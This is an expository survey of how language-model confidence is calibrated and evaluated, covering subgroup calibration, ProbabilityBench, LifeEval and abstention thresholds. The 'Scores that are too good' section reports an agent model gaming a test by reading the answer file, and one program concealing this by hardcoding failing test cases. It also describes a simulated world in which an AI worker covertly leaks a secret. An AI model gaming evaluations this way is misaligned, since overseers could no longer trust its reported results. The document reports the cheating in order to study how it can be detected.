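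It is hard to tell how much of a gap between languages reflects confidence itself, because models know less in some languages and harder questions tend to make any model look more overconfident. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared how well confidence ranks answers in African languages and in English. The gap was large across all questions. On one test, AfriMMLU, it almost disappeared when the researchers chose English questions on which accuracy was as low as in the African languages. It mostly remained when they compared questions of equal difficulty in English.

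The study concludes that neither comparison can separate weaker confidence from harder questions. Matching on accuracy compares the African languages with the hardest English questions, where confidence also ranks answers poorly. Matching on English difficulty ignores the possibility that the same question is harder for the model in Hausa. The study recommends publishing both the raw gap and an adjusted one.

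In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated traits from pairs of tweets, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. When the prompt named the dialect and a GPT-4 model rated each tweet separately, most differences between dialects in the probability of a rating were close to zero. Small differences recurred at high scores, especially for negative traits. These results show that dialect can change a model's confidence, but they do not measure calibration, which would require correct ratings for comparison.

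### How many labels a test needs

Checking subgroups takes far more labels than checking an overall average. If accuracy in a bin is 80%, the margin of error with n labels is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n), so a margin of 0.05 requires about 250 labels. An evaluator with 20 separate subgroups and 10 confidence bins has 200 cells to fill and needs about 50,000 labels, which is 20 times the number of questions in HLE (2,500).

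Even this is optimistic. With 250 labels per cell, the test would miss a true gap of 0.05 about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 500. Models also rarely use all confidence values equally often, so some cells fill much more slowly than others. With 200 cells, a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test in about 10 of them by chance.

The same noise affects published results. Fedorova and colleagues tested their MMLU corrections on 4,126 answers in 39 overlapping topics, with about 160 answers per topic. With 160 answers in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would show an average squared gap of up to about 0.01 by chance. They measured 0.008 with topics alone and 0.010 with topics and reasoning traits, so these figures may be mostly noise. The figure for the worst topic is even less reliable, because the largest of 39 noisy values is likely to have been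 inflated by chance.

Overlap between subgroups reduces the number of labels needed, because one labeled question can count toward its language, its topic and its length. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels that guarantees multicalibration grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. Squaring the number of subgroups, say from 100 to 10,000, roughly doubles the labels required. But halving the tolerance α multiplies their bound by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest subgroup multiplies it by almost 3. These bounds cover the worst case, so real data may need fewer labels.

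### Which subgroups make a fair test

A multicalibrated model can still be badly wrong about any subgroup that nobody listed. Suppose the same four types of question instead had accuracies of 90% for English non-medical questions, 50% for English medical ones, 50% for non-English non-medical ones and 90% for non-English medical ones. Accuracy would be 70% on medical questions, on non-English questions and overall. A constant confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly multicalibrated for those three subgroups but off by 20 points on every type.

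Checking calibration within each combination would expose the error, but each combination has fewer examples. At the extreme, every question is its own subgroup, and calibration would require knowing every true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose requiring calibration within every sufficiently large subgroup that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the input, such as every combination of four attributes. This removes the need to guess in advance which subgroups will be treated badly. However, they also show that finding a miscalibrated subgroup in such a collection can be computationally very hard.

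Some subgroups are unfair tests of calibration, however large they are. Among questions the model answered wrongly, accuracy is zero by definition, so any confidence above zero looks too high. Humanity's Last Exam creates a similar problem for the models used to select its questions.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the point with forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain each day in city A and 0.2 in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so both forecasts were right. But the mayor of A complains that her two sunny days had a much gloomier forecast than B's, though they were just as sunny. On the sunny days alone, the forecast was 80 points too high in A and 20 points too high in B. The forecaster could not know in advance which days would be sunny, so even the true probabilities fail when checked only on those days.

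A fair subgroup must therefore depend only on features that are known before the outcome and available to the predictor. The true difficulty of the exam questions in the hard-easy example fails the second condition. Reasoning traits meet both, because a system can read the reasoning before anyone marks the answer.

### When labels are worse for some groups

All these comparisons assume that the labels are equally accurate in every subgroup. Suppose a model's answers with confidence 0.9 are correct 90% of the time in each of two languages, but a judge mislabels 2% of answers in the first language and 15% in the second. Measured accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88% in the first and 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% in the second, so the model looks overconfident by 12 points in the second language. A multicalibration algorithm would lower its confidence there to 0.78, making it underconfident.

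This could have happened in the biography study. Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B check each claim against Wikipedia. A true claim about a little-known person is less likely to appear there, so the checker may count it as false. People with few Wikidata properties probably have shorter articles too. The large calibration gaps for this group may therefore partly reflect missing reference material, and checking more claims the same way would not show how much. Human reviewers would have to check a sample from each subgroup against better sources.

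### Calibration and equal error rates

Calibration within subgroups also conflicts with another idea of equal treatment, which is that a model should make the same kinds of mistakes equally often in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions for two groups of people. Translated from risk scores to confidence, they are:

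- **Calibration within groups:** In each group, a share v of the answers with confidence v are correct.
- **Balance for correct answers:** Correct answers have the same mean confidence in both groups.
- **Balance for wrong answers:** Wrong answers have the same mean confidence in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores from 0 to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, which here means equal accuracy. They also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of those cases holds approximately.

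A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be the accuracy in a group, c the mean confidence of its correct answers and w the mean confidence of its wrong ones. Calibration makes the group's mean confidence equal to its accuracy, so p = p × c + (1 − p) × w. Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = w/(1 − c).

If c and w are the same in both groups, the right side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where c = 1 and w = 0.

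The original model, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, meets both balance conditions and fails only on calibration within groups. Correcting its confidence to 0.9 in group A and 0.4 in group B calibrates it within each group but breaks both balance conditions, because correct and wrong answers alike now have a mean confidence of 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B. A system that withholds answers with confidence below 0.5 would show every wrong answer in A and withhold every correct answer in B. More information about individual questions would reduce this imbalance but could not remove it without perfect prediction.

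The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Kleinberg and colleagues report that journalists found the tool more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and more often underestimated it for white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups had different rearrest rates and no tool predicts perfectly.

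Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues generally prefer calibration. One of their examples is Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. If a testing company lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi Jews to equalize error rates, it would give them worse information about their health. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that someone may have good reason to depart from accurate predictions, for instance when a group repays fewer loans because past discrimination has lowered its incomes.

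For COMPAS, the choice of reference value matters as much as the choice of condition. Its scores predict arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests in both groups will overstate that group's risk of offending relative to the other's, and evaluators cannot detect this from arrest records alone.

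## Simulated cases with exactly known probabilities

Researchers can avoid the shortcomings of real records by simulating the process that produces the outcomes. If they write all the rules of the simulation, they can calculate the correct confidence for each case without collecting labels.

Dai and colleagues built three such worlds for ProbabilityBench, which they published in October 2026. In one, a conference accepts or rejects papers. In another, companies repay their debts or default. In the third, an AI worker may be leaking a secret to other AI systems.

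### A paper with a score of 12

In each world, hidden factors determine the outcome and a memo reveals some of them. The model reads the memo and estimates the probability of the outcome. The simulated conference rates every paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight factors and weights the factors differently for theoretical, empirical and applied papers. The table shows the scoring of a theoretical paper from one of the published memos.

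| Factor | Description in the memo | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Modest changes to existing techniques | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Significance | Narrow interest | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Technical validity | Sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Supporting evidence | 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison with earlier work | Partly developed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
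| Reproducibility | Partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The total is 12.0. Some pairs of top ratings add a bonus of 0.6, but this paper has neither pair. The conference then adds a random adjustment that does not appear in any memo. It accepts the paper if the result is at least 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw. The adjustment is 0 with probability 0.72. It is +1, +2, +3, +4 or +5 with probabilities 0.09, 0.03, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001 (0.14 in total), and the corresponding negative values have the same probabilities.

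With a score of 12, the paper is accepted unless the adjustment is negative, so its probability of acceptance is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. With a score of 11, it needs a positive adjustment, which has a probability of 0.14. If a memo leaves scores of 11 and 12 equally likely, the probability of acceptance is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.50.

In general, the probability of acceptance given a memo is the total probability of the hidden states that would produce that memo and lead to acceptance, divided by the total probability of all the hidden states that would produce it. The peer-review world has 216,513 combinations of paper type, factor levels and adjustment, few enough for a computer to calculate both totals exactly.

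### The same paper with less information

Dai and colleagues made three versions of each world, which reveal different amounts of information. The table shows the correct probability for the same paper in each version, calculated from the published rules.

| Version | Factors missing from the memo | Probability for this paper | Bayes error over all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0.86 | 3.4% |
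| Medium | Novelty | 0.93 | 9.1% |
| High | Novelty and technical validity | 0.80 | 10.9% |

Leaving out novelty raises the probability because this paper has the lowest novelty level, and a reader who doesn't know that must allow for a higher one. Also leaving out technical validity lowers the probability because the reader can no longer rule out a flaw. Each of the three probabilities is exactly right for a reader of the corresponding memo. Someone who also knew the random adjustment would give a probability of 0 or 1.

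The last column shows the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can achieve with the visible information. For a memo with an acceptance probability of 0.86, the best guess is "accept", which is wrong 14% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of these error rates over all memos. Each version is named after its Bayes error.

### Keeping the probability intact in text

The wording of a memo could change the probability. If the writer knew the decisions and described rejected papers in a gloomier tone, the tone would help predict the decision, and 0.86 would be too high for a gloomy memo. Leaving out the clarity rating would also change the probability, by removing information.

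ProbabilityBench avoids both problems by using fixed templates. Software writes each memo from the visible attributes alone, so the text contains no other clue to the outcome. Each factor level has its own phrase or range of numbers, so a reader can recover every visible attribute from the text. The probability of the outcome given the memo therefore equals its probability given the visible attributes. Each memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures, which the model has to learn to ignore.

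### KL divergence

When evaluators know the exact probability p, they can compare it directly with the model's probability q. Dai and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two possible outcomes is

KL = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. For the paper with p = 0.86, it is 0.07 for a model that reports 0.70, 0.29 for one that reports 0.50, and 0.25 for one that reports 0.99. The divergence rises sharply when a model is wrongly near-certain, so an estimate 13 points too high here scores almost as badly as one 36 points too low.

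KL divergence also allows comparisons across tasks because it leaves out the unavoidable part of log loss. The perfect forecaster of coin flips had a higher log loss than someone who reported 0.70 for an outcome with a 95% chance, but has a lower KL divergence (0 versus 0.20).

If a model reports 0 or 1 for an uncertain outcome, its KL divergence is infinite. Dai and colleagues therefore treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. This affected 1,149 of the 42,300 probabilities in their main comparison, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so that model's average depends partly on these limits.

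### Sixteen models

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models on the Medium version of each world. Eight were ordinary language models, which write text, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly. Before each test memo, the models saw 25 other memos with their outcomes but not their probabilities. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a typical use of the decision model Jev, estimating whether a customer's message asks for a refund so that other software can act on the answer.

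OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are language models listed at $2 per million input tokens. The cheapest model in every world was the decision model Perplexity Decider, at $0.02. In 14 cases, no other model was both cheaper and closer to the truth, and ten of those cases involved decision models. Each average covers about 900 memos, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that the differences between neighboring models are statistically significant.

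A separate test varied the number of examples given to two models. In the peer-review world, Jev's KL divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI language model, it rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved with examples in the credit world. In the leaking world, Jev hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples.

A forecaster who ignored the memos and always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24% would be perfectly calibrated. Their KL divergence in the Medium peer-review world, calculated from the published figures, would be about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than this forecaster, possibly because it treated patterns in a few chance outcomes as firm rules. The experiment did not test this explanation, and Luna's results varied widely between repetitions.

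### Scores that are too good

The Bayes error can also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues had Luna, working as an agent, write programs to predict the outcomes. In some runs Luna had only 50 labeled training memos, while in others it also had the test memos with their answers and was told to maximize accuracy on them. One program for the credit world looked up the answers and got 100% of the test labels right, although the highest expected accuracy without access to the answers was 97.5%.

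Scored against the exact probabilities, the same program had an expected accuracy of only 96.1%. Suppose the paper with an acceptance probability of 0.86 is rejected because of an unlucky adjustment. A program that copies "reject" from the answer file gains a point on the test, even though "reject" is the wrong prediction for 86% of papers with that memo.

A program for the leaking world was harder to detect. It used the correct rule but also listed 11 test cases in which the rule happened to fail. Deleting the answer file did not change its predictions, because the program already contained those answers. It too got every test label right, but its expected accuracy was 96.2%, two percentage points below the best possible.

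### Estimating the Bayes error without the rules

On real data, evaluators have to estimate the Bayes error and usually cannot check the estimate. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) notes that researchers had compared such estimators only on simple synthetic data. Dai and colleagues tested two estimators in the simulated peer-review and credit worlds.

The simpler estimator predicts that each case will have the same outcome as the most similar case in the data. If both cases have an acceptance probability of 0.86, their outcomes differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time, and a formula converts this 24% back into the Bayes error of 14%. But in a limited sample, even the most similar case may have a quite different probability. The outcomes then differ more often, and the estimator counts the extra disagreement as unavoidable error. With 4,000 cases,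 the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially in the Low version. Removing the irrelevant details reduced the problem but did not solve it. An evaluator who relied on these estimates could wrongly conclude that a model had no room to improve.

Another approach estimates the Bayes error by collecting many human labels per case and averaging the share that the less common label receives. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applied it to CIFAR-10H, the set of small, blurry photographs with about 50 labels each, after grouping the ten classes into animals and everything else. The estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing model, although no model can beat the true Bayes error except by luck or by overfitting the test.

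Having too few labels cannot explain this, because it lowers the estimate. If an image has two labels and each is equally likely to be either of two classes, the less common label's expected share is 25%, not 50%. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to a labeling mismatch, in which the CIFAR-10H annotators saw shrunken photographs but the original labels in effect came from the full-size ones. The annotators' disagreement therefore measures how hard the small photographs are for people to classify, which can differ from how well a photograph predicts its original label.

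Ushio and colleagues also show that calibration alone does not fix such estimates. Suppose half of all images show animals and every image is perfectly clear, so the Bayes error is zero. Giving every image a 0.5 probability of showing an animal is calibrated, but it leads to an estimated Bayes error of 50%. To address this, they keep the order of the human-based probabilities and adjust the values to fit one original label per image. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow, provided the original order was correct.

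### Errors in measuring calibration

Dai and colleagues also tested an estimator of multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration within many overlapping subgroups. When they gave it the true probabilities as forecasts, the correct result was zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size. In the peer-review world, the estimator takes the largest gap over 54 groups and ten confidence bins, and chance alone makes some of these 540 gaps positive.

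The estimates moved toward the correct values as the samples grew. They also correctly showed that the constant forecast was much worse than a fitted model, so the estimator can detect large errors. But on real data, a small positive estimate does not show that a model is miscalibrated.

### Repeated labels for the same case

Collecting more than one label per case can distinguish ambiguous cases from a mix of clear ones. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing an injury that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show such an injury and half clearly do not. One doctor's opinion per scan produces an even split in both situations. If two doctors independently judge each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the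 clear ones.

Ahdritz and colleagues use such repeated labels to estimate how the true probabilities vary among cases with the same forecast. They calculate the share of positive labels for each case and compare the distribution of these shares with the model's prediction. With few labels, the shares vary by chance even when the true probabilities are all the same. If every scan has a true probability of 0.5, two labels per scan give a share of 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The shares differ from the true probability by 0.25 on average.

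ProbabilityBench shows that a good fit to pairs of labels can be misleading. Dai and colleagues fitted a distribution to such pairs in the credit world. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was only 0.017 away from the true distribution of pairs but 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. An evaluator without the exact probabilities would see only the good fit to the pairs.

More labels per case reduce the difference. Ahdritz and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. They also show that two labels per case are enough for a good estimate of the average randomness within a group, based on how often the pairs disagree, but not enough to reveal the whole distribution. No method that needs several labels per case works for events that happen only once, such as a particular patient's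 recovery.

### LifeEval

The probabilities in LifeEval come from real death rates. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also stated their confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The researchers calculated the right confidence from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. For every age in the range, they multiplied the chance of living that long by the chance of then dying at that age, and added the results. Suppose a man has a 55% chance of reaching 79, and the chances of dying at 79, 80 and 81 are 5%, 5.5% and 6%. The chance that he dies at 79 is 0.55 × 0.05 = 2.8%. Adding 2.9% for 80 and 3.0% for 81, a guess of 80 has about a 9% chance of being within one year.

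On the narrowest ranges, the 11 models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but the average probability was 9.6%. On the widest ranges, they reported 80.5% when the probability was 92.0%. Each question stated its range, which made the difficulty plain, but the models' confidence did not change enough with the range.

The table shows results for six of the models. In the last column, 0 means confidence falls exactly as much as the best achievable probability does, and 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty.

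| Model | Average probability | Average confidence | ECE | Effect of difficulty on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The best possible guesses would have an average probability of 57%, so all six models guessed almost equally well. The differences in calibration therefore come almost entirely from the models' confidence.

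Some models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence of memorization in about 71% of answers from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in none from Claude Haiku 3. Memorization cannot explain all the good results, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated and showed strong evidence of it in only one of 751 answers. Overconfidence on hard questions remained when the researchers excluded every answer with any sign of memorized values, although this left only 35 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

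### What the simulations leave out

Real reviews and credit reports are much messier than ProbabilityBench's templates. A reviewer may contradict themselves or hint at a doubt without stating it, so judging the text also requires interpreting it. A language model could write more natural memos, but someone would then have to show that the model's wording doesn't add or remove information about the outcome.

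The rules are also invented, so a model that sees no examples can rely only on what it knows about real conferences. Its KL divergence depends partly on how closely the invented conference resembles real ones, so Luna's lead over Jev without examples need not mean that Luna judges uncertainty better. The best model also differed between worlds, so it is risky to predict from these results which model would be best for a hospital or a court.

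In the leaking world, an AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. According to one memo, the secret is between "a" and "h", and the identifier has an "h" at the relevant position. A leaked letter would always fall in that range, while a random letter would do so 8 times out of 26, so the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26) = 0.76. This exact probability assumes a reader who knows all the rules, but the models in the comparison saw only 25 examples.

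A model that has not learned which position matters has no basis for favoring either answer, so it should report 0.5. If it does so every time, it will be perfectly calibrated, yet its average KL divergence in the Medium version of this world would be about 0.47. A high KL divergence can therefore mean that a model hasn't learned the rules, that it handles its uncertainty badly, or both.

LifeEval's probabilities depend on information in the same way. They apply to a person known only by sex and a minimum age, and they assume that 2022 death rates will continue. An insurer who also knew Alice's blood pressure could make a better forecast for her than one based on the life table, but an evaluator using the table as the reference would count the improvement as an error.

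## Who sets the threshold for abstaining

A system that acts on its confidence needs an abstention threshold, a value below which it withholds its answer or passes the case to a person. An evaluator can measure calibration without choosing this threshold. An answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being wrong whether the user is a pharmacist or a quiz player, but the pharmacist has much more reason to check it.

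### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

If we write t for the right-hand side, making a chosen t the break-even point requires a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify an input.

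The same reasoning works with money. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a check that catches every error costs $10, the system should skip the check only when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 10, where p is its chance of being right, so the threshold is 0.9. If the check costs $25, the threshold falls to 0.75. The threshold also depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which, like these costs, can't be determined from the model's confidence. If review is free but the reviewer is right only 85% of the time on such cases, the system should send the reviewer only those cases where its own chance of being right is below 0.85.

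The rule also depends on the confidence being right for the case at hand. The earlier model always reports 0.8 but is right 90% of the time in group A and 40% in group B. With a threshold of 0.75 it answers everything, and its average score is +0.2, so answering looks worthwhile. But questions in group A score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 on average, while those in group B score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. If the model reported 0.9 and 0.4 instead, it would answer only the questions in group A, which make up 80% of the total, and the average would rise to 0.8 × 0.6 = +0.48. With a threshold of 0.85, the model that always reports 0.8 would withhold every answer, including those in group A, which are right often enough to meet the threshold.

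### Stating the threshold in the test

Most benchmarks implicitly set the threshold at zero. They give no points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

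The paper proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, penalize wrong answers, with the penalty explained in the instructions. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but that harm varies by application and user, and developers would be unlikely to agree on one figure. If the instructions state the threshold, grading is fair even when the number is arbitrary or random. A single model can then be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated value, which the paper calls behavioral calibration. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to whoever writes the prompt.

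An unstated threshold can decide which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When the instructions ruled out abstaining, o4-mini scored 20.2% and GPT-5-mini scored 21.8%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from weaker factual knowledge.

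The same paper reports tests of four larger models with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores with a 1-point penalty for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
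| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and adding the safeguard helped further. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered each model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer competing on accuracy would have dropped it. The models abstained more at higher thresholds but still answered too often. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

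The *Nature* version acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that abstains well when given the penalty for errors may still misjudge how much a mistake matters in an ordinary conversation. Unlike an invented acronym, a wrong load limit for an elevator can cause harm.

### Benchmarks that penalize errors

Some evaluators now penalize wrong answers, but they choose the penalty themselves. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions on the grounds that most tests reward guessing. Its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2025), gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 0.5 for every subject, including health and law. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes this kind of score as arguably better than plain accuracy, but not right for every use.

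When the benchmark came out, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which followed in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 out of 100 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. If each error subtracted 9 points, as it does at a threshold of 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. This is not a forecast, because the model might well abstain more if it were told about the higher penalty. But a high rank at a threshold of 0.5 is weak evidence that a model suits a use that needs 0.9.

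The choice matters most when models have similar scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Mythos 5.1 would rank first if errors carried no penalty, while a larger penalty would widen Mythos 5's lead.

### Whether models apply a stated threshold

Stating a threshold is useful only if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models and some larger ones. The prompts used the *Nature* paper's wording, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

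| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The extra line changed behavior far more than the threshold did. The jump in abstention to over 90% was mostly a reaction to the wording, but an evaluator might mistake it for caution about risk. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the 12 small versions abstain slightly less, which no consistent rule would produce. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

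Models might fail to follow a threshold because they lack a reliable estimate of their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, yet raising the threshold hardly changed how often it abstained on its own answers. Some small models also used their own assessment of the answer, so their low scores only partly reflect a failure to apply the rule.

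Other studies found similar problems with different prompts. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models continued to answer as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models to abstain on four-option questions when their confidence was below a given value. Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so they tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. According to Moon, GPT-4o instead abstained too often, on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although the best of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

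Training may help, but Moon's attempts had limited success. One OLMo model, trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained with four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding a request to keep the reply short raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 5% to 93%. The larger models in the *Nature* paper responded to the threshold, so model size may partly explain these failures.

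### Tuning the threshold on data

A system's operator can instead take the decision away from the model, by computing a confidence for each answer and using ordinary software to withhold those below a threshold. The software always applies the threshold, and the operator can choose it from past results. The operator still makes a value judgment when deciding what goal to tune the threshold for.

One natural goal in tuning the threshold is to maximize the number of correct decisions, counting both showing a right answer and withholding a wrong one as correct. Showing an answer is then better whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so if confidence is calibrated, the tuned threshold is 0.5. Whoever chose this goal decided, perhaps without noticing, that showing a wrong answer is exactly as bad as withholding a right one.

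Another goal is a maximum error rate, such as at most 5% of the answers shown being wrong. Split conformal prediction, used earlier for intervals around translation scores, similarly turns a chosen coverage into a cut-off. A person still has to choose the error rate or the coverage, and a set of answers can meet an error rate even if some of them fall below a user's threshold. Suppose a system has 80 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and 20 with 0.80. If it shows all of them, about 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 will be wrong, which meets the 5% target because the 80 stronger answers are so reliable. But a user whose break-even point is 0.95 loses 19 points per error, so each of the 20 weaker answers scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 on average, and this user should not accept them.

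Tuning also depends on where the labeled data come from. Moon used labeled questions to convert models' probability of "True" into a calibrated confidence. With labels from the same test, the system answered 46% of the questions at a cut-off of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct. At 0.75, it answered 17%, and 82% were correct. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at 0.75 and scored worse than if it had answered none. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system erred toward abstaining and avoided such a loss. The number of labels also mattered. For one OLMo model at 0.75, the system lost points with 100 labeled questions and gained a few with 200.

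Moon cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one particular penalty outperformed an external threshold when the penalty was high. Such a model has the operator's choice built in, so a user who wants a different penalty would need another model.

### Scores that cover every threshold

Forecasters often don't know what people will do with their forecasts. A weather service publishes a 30% chance of rain, and each reader decides whether to take an umbrella or postpone a wedding. On one view, model developers are in the same position, so they should supply probabilities that are useful at any threshold, and evaluators should not favor one threshold over another.

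Proper scoring rules can be understood in this way. It is easiest to see with an equivalent version of the scoring, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Consider an answer with confidence q, which the system gives whenever q is above t, and average its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

- If the answer is right, it earns 1 at every threshold below q and t at every threshold above. The average is q + (1 − q²)/2, which equals 1 − (1 − q)²/2.
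- If the answer is wrong, it earns 0 at every threshold below q and t at every threshold above. The average is (1 − q²)/2, which equals 1/2 − q²/2.

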